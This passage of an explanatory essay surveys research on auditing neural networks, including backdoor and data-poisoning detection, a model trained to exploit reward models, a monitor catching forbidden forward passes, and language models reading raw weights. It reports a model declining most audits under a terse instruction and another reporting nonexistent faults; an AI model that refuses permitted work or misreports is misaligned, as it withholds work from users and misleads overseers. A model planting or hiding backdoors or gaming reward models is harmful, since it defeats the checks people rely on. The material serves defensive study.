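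This kind of analysis soon becomes difficult as networks grow. The largest network that the researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 weights. Another, with 432 weights, finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Despite substantial effort, they could not fully explain it, but they worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one. Others help to calculate the largest number when one particular position is left out. These values are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. Most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to trace.

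A reviewer can understand five of the network's 16 neurons, which is evidence against the claim that trained networks have no meaningful internal structure. But understanding those five doesn't explain why the network is right 95 per cent of the time rather than 90 or 99. Language models, which can do tasks like this one easily, have billions of weights.

### Training networks with fewer connections

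One response is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron could affect only a few others.

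Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for a circuit, the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code about as well. When the researchers disabled only the units in a circuit, the model became much worse at the task. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that every computation depends on the whole network, at least for these models and tasks.

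The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head is a part of a transformer that controls how much information the network takes from each earlier token. In this circuit, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

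Examining a second circuit revealed a defect. Python programmers can put lists inside lists, and the model has to choose between one closing bracket and two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If two tokens in ten are open brackets, the average is 0.2, but if the list grows to 100 tokens with the same two brackets, it falls to 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would write the wrong number of closing brackets in long lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Finding a defect that tests on short lists would have missed is a small example of what a design review is supposed to achieve.

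The review was only partly static, because the researchers found their circuits by running the model on examples of a task they had already chosen. They spent roughly a day studying each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. They are optimistic that someone could trace the quotation-mark circuit without examples, because its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network and the circuit uses nine of them. They think this would be difficult for the bracket circuit, whose components have about 1,500 connections.

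These models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They hope instead to find patterns in sparse models that also occur in ordinary ones.

### What a single weight is for

A reviewer of an electronic circuit can ask what each resistor is for. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked a similar question about single weights. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and noted where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight mattered mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

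The researchers tested each rule on new text by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule predicted it mattered, and then removing it only in those places. A good rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect in both tests and apply to no more than half of the text. By their strictest measure, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one of Gao's sparse models had a good rule, as did 9.6 per cent in another sparse model. The figure was 1.5 per cent for an ordinary model with the same design as the second sparse model, and 0.4 per cent for a different ordinary model.

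Sparse training therefore seems to make weights much easier to explain, but most still have no short explanation. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not whether its value is right, so they can't yet serve as a designer's notes.

Another approach starts with an ordinary model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced a table of weights W with the product of two tables that contain mostly zeros:

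W ≈ AB.

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that takes a few inputs and affects a few outputs. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 main weight tables in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and one table in a model with 27 billion weights. In tests on single tables, circuits made from these units needed fewer connections than those from competing methods.

Yan and colleagues calculated A and B in two ways, one using only the weights and the other also using activations from sample text. When they allowed a quarter as many nonzero weights as in the original table, the weights-only method copied the table more accurately, with an error of 37 per cent against 41 per cent, but the other method gave a model that behaved more like the original. A file of weights doesn't show which inputs are common, so someone who works from the weights alone can't tell which errors will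 matter in use. With either method, Yan and colleagues still had to run the model to find out which units a task depended on.

### Proving that a circuit matches the network

A circuit found by running examples may match the full network only on those examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used a network verifier to check nearby inputs as well. The verifier had to prove that the network and a proposed circuit, given the same input, would never differ in output by more than a set amount for any picture close to the chosen examples. Starting with the full network, a program removed one part at a time and kept each removal only if the verifier could still prove this.

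For small networks that recognise handwritten digits, only 19 per cent of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the limit for all nearby pictures. For networks that classify small colour photographs, 47 per cent did. All the circuits found with the verifier stayed within the limit, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19 parts instead of 16 for the photographs. But finding each one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, and the method works only on networks that a verifier can handle.

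Even a proved circuit may be only one of several explanations. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network that takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and returns x2. One part of the network copies x2, so that part alone matches the full network. Two other parts together also match it. The first copies x1, and the second returns 1 when x1 and x2 differ. Returning 1 when those two results differ gives x2 again.

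This matters for safety because a reviewer looking for dangerous behaviour needs to know every route to it. In the lift, finding one path by which current reaches the motor doesn't rule out others. Similarly, even if one circuit fully accounts for a network's behaviour on ordinary inputs, another may take over on unusual ones.

### How understanding shortens a proof

Researchers who understand a mechanism should be able to use it in a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) with 151 small transformers trained to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights and one attention head.

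Gross and colleagues multiplied the weight tables together to get two larger, 64-by-64 tables. The first shows how much attention the network gives to each number. On average, it gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. The second shows which answer the network favours when it attends to a given number, and for almost every number this is the number itself. The network therefore finds the largest number by attending to it most and copying it. Lists with several numbers just below the largest are the hardest. If a list contains one 22 and three 21s, for example, the 22 gets only about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53 per cent, of the attention.

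There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so a computer can find a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This exhaustive testing also counts as a proof. A shorter proof treats attention and copying separately, and covers all the lists by checking only those with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the steady rise in attention.

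| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less work than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. It is a small example of the compositionality that Boiten says neural networks lack. The third saves much less work and loses another 25 points.

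The shorter proofs guarantee less because no explanation fits a trained network exactly. The weights also contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to assume their worst possible effect. Suppose ten parts of a network each have an error of up to 0.1. In practice the errors may mostly cancel, but without knowing how they combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as a key obstacle, and it is likely to be worse in networks with many layers. Their proofs are still a useful test of an explanation, since a claim to understand a network is more convincing if it leads to a short proof with a good guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for that purpose.

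### Estimating rare outputs

A reviewer may be able to estimate how often a model will do something dangerous without a complete explanation of how it works. Random tests don't help much if the behaviour is very rare.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to better estimate the probabilities of rare outputs. They used three small language models and eight kinds of random text, and chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs for its estimates.

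Importance sampling uses inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the result for that choice. Suppose a model produces the output only when a text contains a certain word, which appears in one text in a million. A tester who puts the word into half of her texts will see the output in about half of her runs. The word is then 500,000 times as common as normal, so she divides her result by 500,000 and gets about one in a million.

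The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an input that produces the rare output. In its more successful version, the researchers recorded the activations near the end of the network for 65,536 ordinary texts and split each record into two parts. If the parts vary independently, any first part can occur with any second part, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. They then calculated the fraction that would produce the rare output.

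Both approaches did better than random sampling. Importance sampling did best, but it depends on finding the trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that returns a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but anyone who knows how such functions work can estimate the probability of that hash. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no trigger and so estimates the probability as zero, while activation extrapolation tends to overestimate it.

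All of these methods run the model. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described one that uses only the weights. It estimates a network's average output when the inputs are random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Consider a single neuron that multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. The sum also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average after ReLU is then

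5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99.

A tester who averaged 10,000 random runs would typically be wrong by about 0.03. In later layers the values no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method also tracks the simplest departures from them.

The researchers tried the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases it was as accurate as random sampling with less than a hundredth of the calculations. It did even better on rare outputs, where it could sometimes estimate a probability of 1/(100N) to within 30 per cent using about as much computation as N random runs. But it often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised their code.

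The main limitation is that these networks were untrained and had random weights. Training can create complicated relationships between neurons that the method ignores, and a backdoor would presumably be one of them. The researchers hope to extend the method to trained networks, but expect that to be much harder.

### Searching for a planted objective

A more direct way to test interpretability is to hide something in a model and ask people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believed would get a high score from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, including exploiting their mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could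 only send the model messages, did not.

This result is good evidence that more access helps, but weaker evidence that anyone can find an objective by reading weights. The successful teams' methods included breaking the model's activations into simpler features, which requires running the model, and provoking revealing answers, which is ordinary testing. They also searched the training data, which is a static review of the data, not the network. Since the three teams had both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show how much the weights contributed.

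A planted objective may also be easier to find than a deliberately hidden backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is theoretically possible to build backdoors that no efficient inspection can find.

### What would settle the dispute

Researchers have shown that at least some trained networks have parts with recognisable functions. It is less clear whether a reviewer can learn enough from those parts to judge a large model. The successes that relied mainly on examining the weights were with trained networks that had fewer than 10,000 weights, or with larger networks that had not been trained. With language models, researchers have nearly always had to run the model to find a circuit or learn which units matter. Khilar's search for a backdoor trigger, described earlier, did not involve running the suspect model, but it needed a trusted version for comparison.

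The Alignment Research Center proposes the challenge of estimating the accuracy of its 432-weight network from the structure alone, at least as precisely as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. One estimate could be right by luck, so the researchers suggest averaging the error over many copies of the network, each with noise added to its weights. They would consider success a major breakthrough. If capable researchers kept failing on a network this small, it would be hard to argue that they could soon understand a language model in full.

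Repairs would be a better test of Boiten's argument, because he says engineers can't fix one fault in a network without risking new ones elsewhere. Researchers could start with the bracket-counting circuit, change only the connections that cause the model to lose count in long lists, and predict which other tasks the change would affect. If the repair worked and the predictions were right, both here and in many other circuits, including some in ordinary networks, engineers could treat those circuits as components. If repairs kept causing unexpected failures, the circuits would still be useful descriptions of what a network usually does, but a reviewer could not rely on them the way she relies on the parts of a lift.

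## Can language models find defects by reading raw weights?

The largest network that researchers at the Alignment Research Center could more or less understand by hand had 32 weights. A program that read weights for them would remove most of the labour and be the closest thing to a wiring review that a trained network could have. Some researchers have built detectors trained on the weights of many other networks. Since November 2026, others have given a network's weights to a general-purpose language model and asked what it could find.

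### Detectors trained on other networks

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, took sets of networks with the same design, some clean and some with backdoors, and treated every weight as a measurement. Their program picked the 1,000 weights that best separated the two groups, chose a coefficient for each, and added up

score = c1w1 + c2w2 + … + c1000w1000.

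A high score means the network probably has a backdoor, but the detector does not show how the backdoor works or what triggers it.

Huster and colleagues found that the average size of a network's weights was not a useful sign of a backdoor, because backdoored and clean networks overlapped too much. Backdoored networks might be expected to have larger weights, since they have to react strongly to a small trigger. Comparing weights by position is also unreliable, because two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so the 500th weight may do a different job in each. Sorting the weights in each table before comparing networks removes this difference, but it also discards information about which neurons connect.

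On the scale used in *EvalDetectBench*, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, Huster's main detector scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on five of six rounds of TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoors. It scored 0.52 on the other round, where the test networks had different triggers from the training networks. The only method that scored above 0.8 on that round tried to reconstruct the trigger, which involves running the network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes another method that scored 0.76 on a difficult object-detection round by analysing gradients, which also requires running the network.

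Huster's detector generally needed about 50 labelled networks of the same design. That is reasonable for a competition, but a company that receives a new language model won't have 50 more like it with known backdoors.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tried to avoid this requirement. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights to answer questions about tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights each, such as whether one pathway was unusually strong. The training examples included clean networks and networks with harmless oddities, such as dead neurons or added noise, but none with a backdoor. The researchers then combined the model's answers to 13 questions into one suspicion score and tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. The method scored 0.93 on a standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds.

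The breakdown of the mixed test shows what the language model adds to a simple formula. The formula, the best hand-written statistic tried, measures the strength of one route through the network.

| Kind of backdoor | Hand-written statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to evade such statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Very weak | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Uses a different route | 0.52 | 0.74 |

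The formula does slightly better than the Weight Oracle on the backdoor it suits, but no better than guessing on two of the others. The Weight Oracle is never excellent in this test, but it does better than guessing on every backdoor, which matters if the reviewer doesn't know what an attacker has done.

Using language models to find defects by reading raw weights is still far from practical. At the setting that catches 94 per cent of standard backdoors, the method flags 20 per cent of clean networks. If 10 of 1,000 networks had a backdoor, a reviewer would get about 9 correct warnings and 198 false alarms. With no trigger to test, the reviewer would have no quick way to tell them apart.

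The Weight Oracle also doesn't seem to work out what a network computes. Kabra and colleagues first taught a copy of the language model to carry out a small network's calculations from its weights. The copy could do the multiplications but could not chain several steps together. When ordinary code did the steps in between, it was right 99 per cent of the time. When they started the backdoor detector from this copy, its score on the mixed test fell from 0.81 to 0.73. It got better at detecting standard backdoors but worse at detecting weak ones and those that used a different route. Kabra and colleagues accept that their detector finds statistical signs of backdoors rather than the mechanism itself. They didn't test whether a much smaller program, trained on the same harmless oddities, would do as well.

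### Weight-space programming

On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a blog post about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model. As far as outsiders know, Astra has no special training for reading weights. They reported that it could tell from a small network's raw weights which game the network played. It could also write a working network from scratch, one number at a time, in a single reply. One such network had 20,486 weights and scored 517 at a version of Breakout. They called this weight-space programming.

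One proposed use was "auditing without evaluation", in which an AI agent would find "hidden problems or capabilities without ever running inference". The closest thing to a test of this idea had gone badly. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) reports that Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two copies of a language model with 270 million weights had been trained to agree with its user. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that Astra could tell once it was allowed to inspect the models' attention patterns, which required running them.

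The post's experiments also gave Astra several kinds of access. The programmer Matthew Honnibal pointed out that only three used raw weights alone, and that Astra could write and run Python code in all the experiments on language models.

### Which of these two models is poisoned?

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tested the auditing proposal directly in a three-day project, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with 190 million weights each. One was trained without poisoned documents. Another had them mixed in throughout its training, following the design of Souly and colleagues, so that it produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. A third was the clean model given some extra training on poisoned documents at the end.

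Astra got the clean model and one of the poisoned ones as text files, was told that one of the two was poisoned, and had to say which. It could read and write files but could not run code.

Goworek and colleagues also tried adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. In one test, Astra had to tell a harmless adapter from a malicious one. The harmless ones made the model talk as if to a child, or help gloomily and reluctantly. The malicious ones made it lie constantly or run a scam. In another test, the bad adapter had a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help, but only when a keyword was present.

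Since there were always two choices, someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The chance of ten correct guesses in ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The chance of seven or more is

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 176 / 1,024 ≈ 0.17,

where the four numbers count the ways to get exactly seven, eight, nine and ten right. The same calculation for the other tests gives these results:

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
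|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned during training | 10 of 10 | 0.001 |
| Model poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 0.17 |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 0.01 |
| Backdoored adapter, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 0.89 |
| Backdoored adapter, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 0.43 |

Astra's result on the model poisoned during training was almost certainly not due to random guessing, and its result on the malicious adapters probably wasn't either. Random guessing could explain the other three results. Astra did not identify a trigger or describe what the bad model did in any of the tests.

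The odds overstate the result because they treat each run as a separate problem. All ten runs on the model poisoned during training compared the same two files, and Astra gave the same evidence each time. If it had wrongly identified the clean file as suspicious, it might have repeated that mistake in all ten runs. The result shows that Astra can consistently tell this pair apart, but not that it would succeed with ten different pairs. The 32 runs on malicious adapters also used only four different adapters.

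Astra found real evidence in the successful case but misinterpreted it. A model's vocabulary includes some special tokens that almost never occur in ordinary text. In the clean model, the weights for these tokens still looked like their random starting values, but in the poisoned model, training had changed them. Astra concluded that these tokens were the trigger, but the changes probably came from the gibberish in the poisoned documents, which was drawn from the whole vocabulary, including special tokens. An attacker who wanted the model to write plausible lies would use ordinary words and might leave no such trace.

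This also makes the task easier than it sounds. A short script could list the tokens whose weights changed in only one of the two files, although Goworek and colleagues report no such comparison. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, picked the right file in 23 of the 28 runs it finished, but in only 8 of 21 on the model poisoned afterwards.

That second model differs from the clean one by small changes spread over all its weights. Astra often recognised that the two files were closely related but could rarely identify the later one. It mostly pointed to the weights for the token that ends a text, and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early. Khilar's method of subtracting a trusted version's weights is meant for this situation, but subtracting 190 million pairs of numbers requires a program, and Astra wasn't allowed to write one.

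Astra did no better than chance on backdoored adapters, and this failure is the most important for safety. A backdoor affects only the answers that follow a trigger, so testers are also most likely to miss this kind of defect. A malicious personality affects every answer and therefore probably requires larger or more widespread changes to the weights than a backdoor does.

### Networks that a model wrote

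Elsewhere in the same work, language models read a network accurately. Goworek and colleagues first repeated the Breakout experiment, and Astra's new networks scored 514, 550 and 307. They then gave a network of the original high-scoring kind to Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate it into an ordinary Python program. They let the models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

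The Breakout network from the original post is readable because it was a program to begin with. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 neurons in the first layer do anything. In both translations, two of those six track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column. Many of its weights are in the hundreds, so its neurons are either fully off or fully on, like an "if" statement. Bollig's first network, with its weights of 1, −1 and 0, is readable for the same reason.

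Goworek and colleagues report that training, by contrast, sets nearly all of the weights in a Breakout network, with a typical size of 0.08. Astra and Opus 5.5 still named the game for each of four trained networks in all 12 runs apiece. Their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so they were using the numbers. But most of the information they used was in the first layer.

In these networks, each input stands for one kind of object at one square of a 10-by-10 board. If a paddle never appears at some square, training leaves the weights for that input at their small starting values. The first layer therefore roughly maps where each kind of object appeared. A few lines of code can draw this map, in which a person can see the paddle along the bottom row of Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

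Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games to test whether Astra could read anything deeper. In one, an agent whacks moles that pop up in nine holes. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier version of the network had learned to use only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six, which is good evidence that it was reading the weights rather than guessing. But it described the agent as collecting a mole by stepping on its square, when the agent has to stand there and choose a separate action. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout well but never identified the ship as the source of the shots, and it called the game Frogger every time.

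The third game was the exception. The agent never left the middle row, yet the weights for "up" and "down" were strong. In one of three runs, Astra reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the agent, and correctly suggested that they fired at targets above and below. A reviewer would need to make this sort of inference routinely. As Goworek and colleagues point out, an audit has to catch what a network does, but in these games Astra mostly worked out where things were.

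The translation into Python is therefore weak evidence about trained networks. It shows that a language model can read a design, including its flaws, that another language model wrote into weights. Even for networks written this way, the method seems to depend on the task being one that a simple program can do. No such program exists for recognising handwritten digits, and when Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network to do it, its networks classified 50 per cent of images correctly. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82 per cent right, and ordinary training gets 97 per cent.

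### Auditing small medical networks

A reviewer has a better chance of finding a defect if there is a specification to compare the network with. Nusrat and Nusrat trained small networks to check requests for radiotherapy plans against four written rules and send any that broke a rule to a physicist. They planted a flaw in each of 18 networks, most with only 433 weights, then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the rules and the weights, with no tools.

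Opus 5.5 named the broken rule in 16 of the 18. One of the flaws was a shifted threshold, and it shows how a reviewer can find a defect from the numbers alone. A request has to go to a physicist if its limit on the dose to the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows. Let d be the shortfall in grays, the unit of radiation dose. A neuron that checks this rule computes roughly

ReLU(w × d/10 + b),

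which becomes positive when d is greater than −10b/w. If w is 4 and b is −1, the neuron does nothing until the shortfall reaches 2.5 grays. It should respond as soon as there is any shortfall. In the three networks with this flaw, the first such neuron switched on at between 2.5 and 2.7 grays, and Opus 5.5 found all three by calculating these points.

A short script can do the same calculation. Nusrat and Nusrat wrote one statistic for shifted thresholds and another for rules that the network ignored, and the two statistics together found every flaw of those types. The researchers knew which flaws they had planted when they chose the statistics, while Opus 5.5 had to decide what to look for. Opus 5.5 also found one of the three hidden triggers, none of which either statistic found.

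Opus 5.5 also found the ignored rules and the shifted threshold when it could only query the network, using at most 150 requests. This was tested on one network for each flaw and took two to three minutes, faster than reading the weights. Because the rules were exact enough to write as code, a program could also compare each network's decisions with the correct ones on about 400,000 requests. This separated every flawed network from every healthy one and took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks.

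Healthy networks were harder to audit than broken ones. Opus 5.5 cleared only two of the five healthy networks without being forced to answer, and tentatively cleared a third when its time ran out. It reported a nonexistent fault in the fourth, and its attempted repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. An automatic safety filter interrupted several of these audits, so the model's true ability may be better. But a hospital that wants to use a network needs an auditor that can tell when nothing is wrong.

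The repairs went better, and they bear on Boiten's argument that engineers can't fix one fault in a network without risking others. Opus 5.5 removed all 16 flaws it found, typically by changing three weights, and in 14 cases no correct decision among about 420,000 became wrong. Some repairs used such large weights that they failed in the lower-precision arithmetic that computers often use to run networks quickly. In several of these cases, the repaired network stopped sending any requests to a physicist, which is the dangerous way for it to fail.

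### Reading or calculating?

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tried to separate the value of seeing the weights from the value of being able to calculate. They trained networks on simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and planted a relationship in most of them, such as a laboratory value that raised the risk of death only above 6. Astra then had to explain what each network computed. It worked under one of three conditions:

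- it saw the weights but had no tools
- it had a calculator that held both the weights and a function for running the network
- it had a calculator that could run the network but did not reveal the weights

Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. It was unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights, where it found a relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three runs. Astra reported that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned, so it had worked out how the risk changed around one typical patient and assumed that the same slope applied everywhere. This method can be inaccurate when the relationship is curved. For example, a risk that rises only above 6 has hardly any slope at 5, so a slope calculated there would miss the rise.

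With a calculator, Astra found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without the relationship. Hiding the weights made no measurable difference.

The same was true when Liu and Yang planted a bias. In one network's training data, many deaths of women farmers over 65 had gone unrecorded, so the network underestimated their risk. Astra found this group in all six runs with a calculator, three with the weights and three without. A script that searched combinations of patient characteristics also found the group, in less than a second, although it put the age boundary at 70. Liu and Yang knew what form the bias took when they wrote the script, which gave it an advantage.

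The instruction's wording also affected whether Astra attempted the task. With a one-sentence instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audits and repairs, usually because the question had no unique answer. With a longer instruction that told it to pick a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. An evaluation that counted refusals as failures would have badly underestimated Astra's ability.

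Liu and Yang conclude that computation mattered and access to the weights did not. This seems right for their networks, and it weakens the case for static review, because a hospital could get the same audit by querying the network without seeing the file. But their planted defects were easy to find with queries. Each network had at most 20 inputs, and each defect affected a broad range of patients, so a program could vary the inputs and detect changes in the output. The same method would not reveal a backdoor with a four-token trigger. Liu and Yang also did not test Astra under the conditions of a static reviewer with a computer, who could calculate with the weights but not run the network.

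*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) comes closer to that condition. It has 42 tasks, and its reading tasks let an AI agent do arithmetic on the weights but forbid forward passes. Because a forward pass is itself arithmetic, the benchmark includes a monitor that flags any sequence of the agent's calculations that looks like one layer feeding into the next.

On the ten reading tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. Some of these tasks resemble an audit. In one, the agent compares a model's weights before and after extra training and must identify the concept that the training taught. The scores are encouraging, but Marasini and colleagues report only an average for the ten tasks, so we can't tell how well the agents did on this one. Each task is scored against a reference solution that uses scripts or other standard methods. In half of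 the 42 tasks, the reference solution used only what the agent could use. In the rest, it needed something extra, such as example inputs, so it shows that a solution exists but not that anyone could find it from the weights.

The agents also struggled with a judgement that an auditor would need to make. In five tasks, they had to tell a difficult repair from one that was impossible because the model had never learned the skill. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would get, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. All the scores are lower bounds, because the monitor gave zero to any run it flagged as suspicious and nobody has reviewed those runs yet. It flagged 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 38 runs.

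### When a familiar answer fits

A language model's training data describes many public datasets and networks, so the model may recognise a type of network without understanding the specific one it is given. Ahmed tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and networks of about 125,000 weights that classify small pictures. Opus 5.5 received every weight as text, had no tools, and had to say what the pictures showed.

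Opus 5.5 correctly identified CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, as the training data for two networks. By convention, four of the ten outputs stand for vehicles and six for animals, and Opus 5.5 found this division in the last layer's weights. The pattern is real, but a standard statistical calculation finds it too. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs without changing what the network could do. Opus 5.5 found the vehicle group in its new position but named the outputs as if they were still in the usual order. It interpreted nine pairs of categories and got all of them wrong, describing cars and lorries as deer and horses.

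Opus 5.5 made the same kind of mistake with less well-known data. It identified all three networks trained on photographs of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks. It also mistook a network that classifies satellite pictures with 99.6 per cent accuracy for an animal classifier, and labelled the output for trees "frog", partly because a feature connected to that output responded to green.

This doesn't show that the models rely only on memory. Opus 5.5 correctly worked out from the weights that one network had stopped training after about three steps, which it can't have remembered. Goworek and colleagues found similar evidence for Astra, which wrote equally good networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else. Ahmed mostly ran each test once, on a different model from Astra. Few readers, human or model, could trace 125,000 weights without a calculator.

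Opus 5.5 read some of the numbers correctly, then relied on what it already knew to interpret them. In the radiotherapy audits, all four false claims concerned the same rule, which Opus 5.5 had ranked as the most likely to fail without seeing any weights. A false report that names a plausible defect and cites real numbers to support it may be harder to dismiss than an ordinary false alarm.

### The missing experiment

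The evidence is new and thin. Apart from the two trained detectors, all of these studies are preprints or working notes from November 2026, with only a few runs of most tests. Nearly all the networks are tiny. The models under study also helped produce the results. Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote most of the code for the Turing Institute's tests, which nobody has independently reviewed, and Ahmed used Claude to score Claude's answers. Nusrat and Nusrat did publish every answer and script, so others can check them.

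So far, language models can find some defects in networks of a few hundred or a few thousand weights, but they usually do no better than a script written for the purpose. When the network being inspected is a real language model, even a small one, the best result is identifying which of two weight files looks odd.

No experiment has yet combined the conditions needed for a fair test of this kind of review. Astra had no calculator when it inspected a real poisoned language model, and when it did have one, the networks were either written by a model or simple enough to query. A better experiment would use several dozen language models, half of them with backdoors. The triggers would be too long to find by querying, and the payloads would be ordinary text. The auditor would get one model at a time, with no clean version for comparison, and would not know how many had backdoors. It could do any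 calculation on the weights except a forward pass, under a monitor like the one in WeightBench. A team with scripts and a team that could only query the models would get the same budget.

The auditor would have to name the trigger. Guessing which of two files is bad succeeds half the time, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing even a one-token trigger succeeds only once in 50,000 attempts. Naming one trigger correctly would therefore be stronger evidence than choosing the right file ten times in a row. False alarms would also be easy to identify, because anyone could type the trigger and watch what the model did. If an auditor found even a third of the triggers this way, while the other two teams found almost none, static review would have found defects in a trained language model that testing missed. If the auditor kept failing even with a calculator and plenty of time, the most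 likely explanation would be that Astra's success with the Turing Institute's poisoned model depended on the traces left by gibberish.

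## What a design review of a whole AI system could examine

A language model on its own only produces text. It can read a mailbox or delete a file because ordinary software passes text to it and carries out what it writes. Programmers wrote that software, so a reviewer can examine it like any other design, even if nobody can find a backdoor in the model's weights. How much of the risk such a review would cover remains in dispute.

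### The parts a reviewer can read

At least five parts of an AI system are open to static review:

- **The surrounding software.** *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an agent that received a valid identifier and then supplied a different one to the next program. A design that relies on the model to copy identifiers out of a conversation invites this mistake. In one industrial case, engineers had ordinary code hold the exact values instead.
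- **Permissions.** OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.
- **Data flows.** A reviewer can trace whose text reaches the model and where the model's output can go.
- **Training records.** Removing race from the training data may not prevent racial bias, for example, because a network can infer race from postcodes. Someone who reads the list of data fields can notice the postcodes. Records of who could add documents also matter, since 250 poisoned ones were enough to plant a backdoor.
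- **The safety case.** A reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the claim that the system is safe enough.

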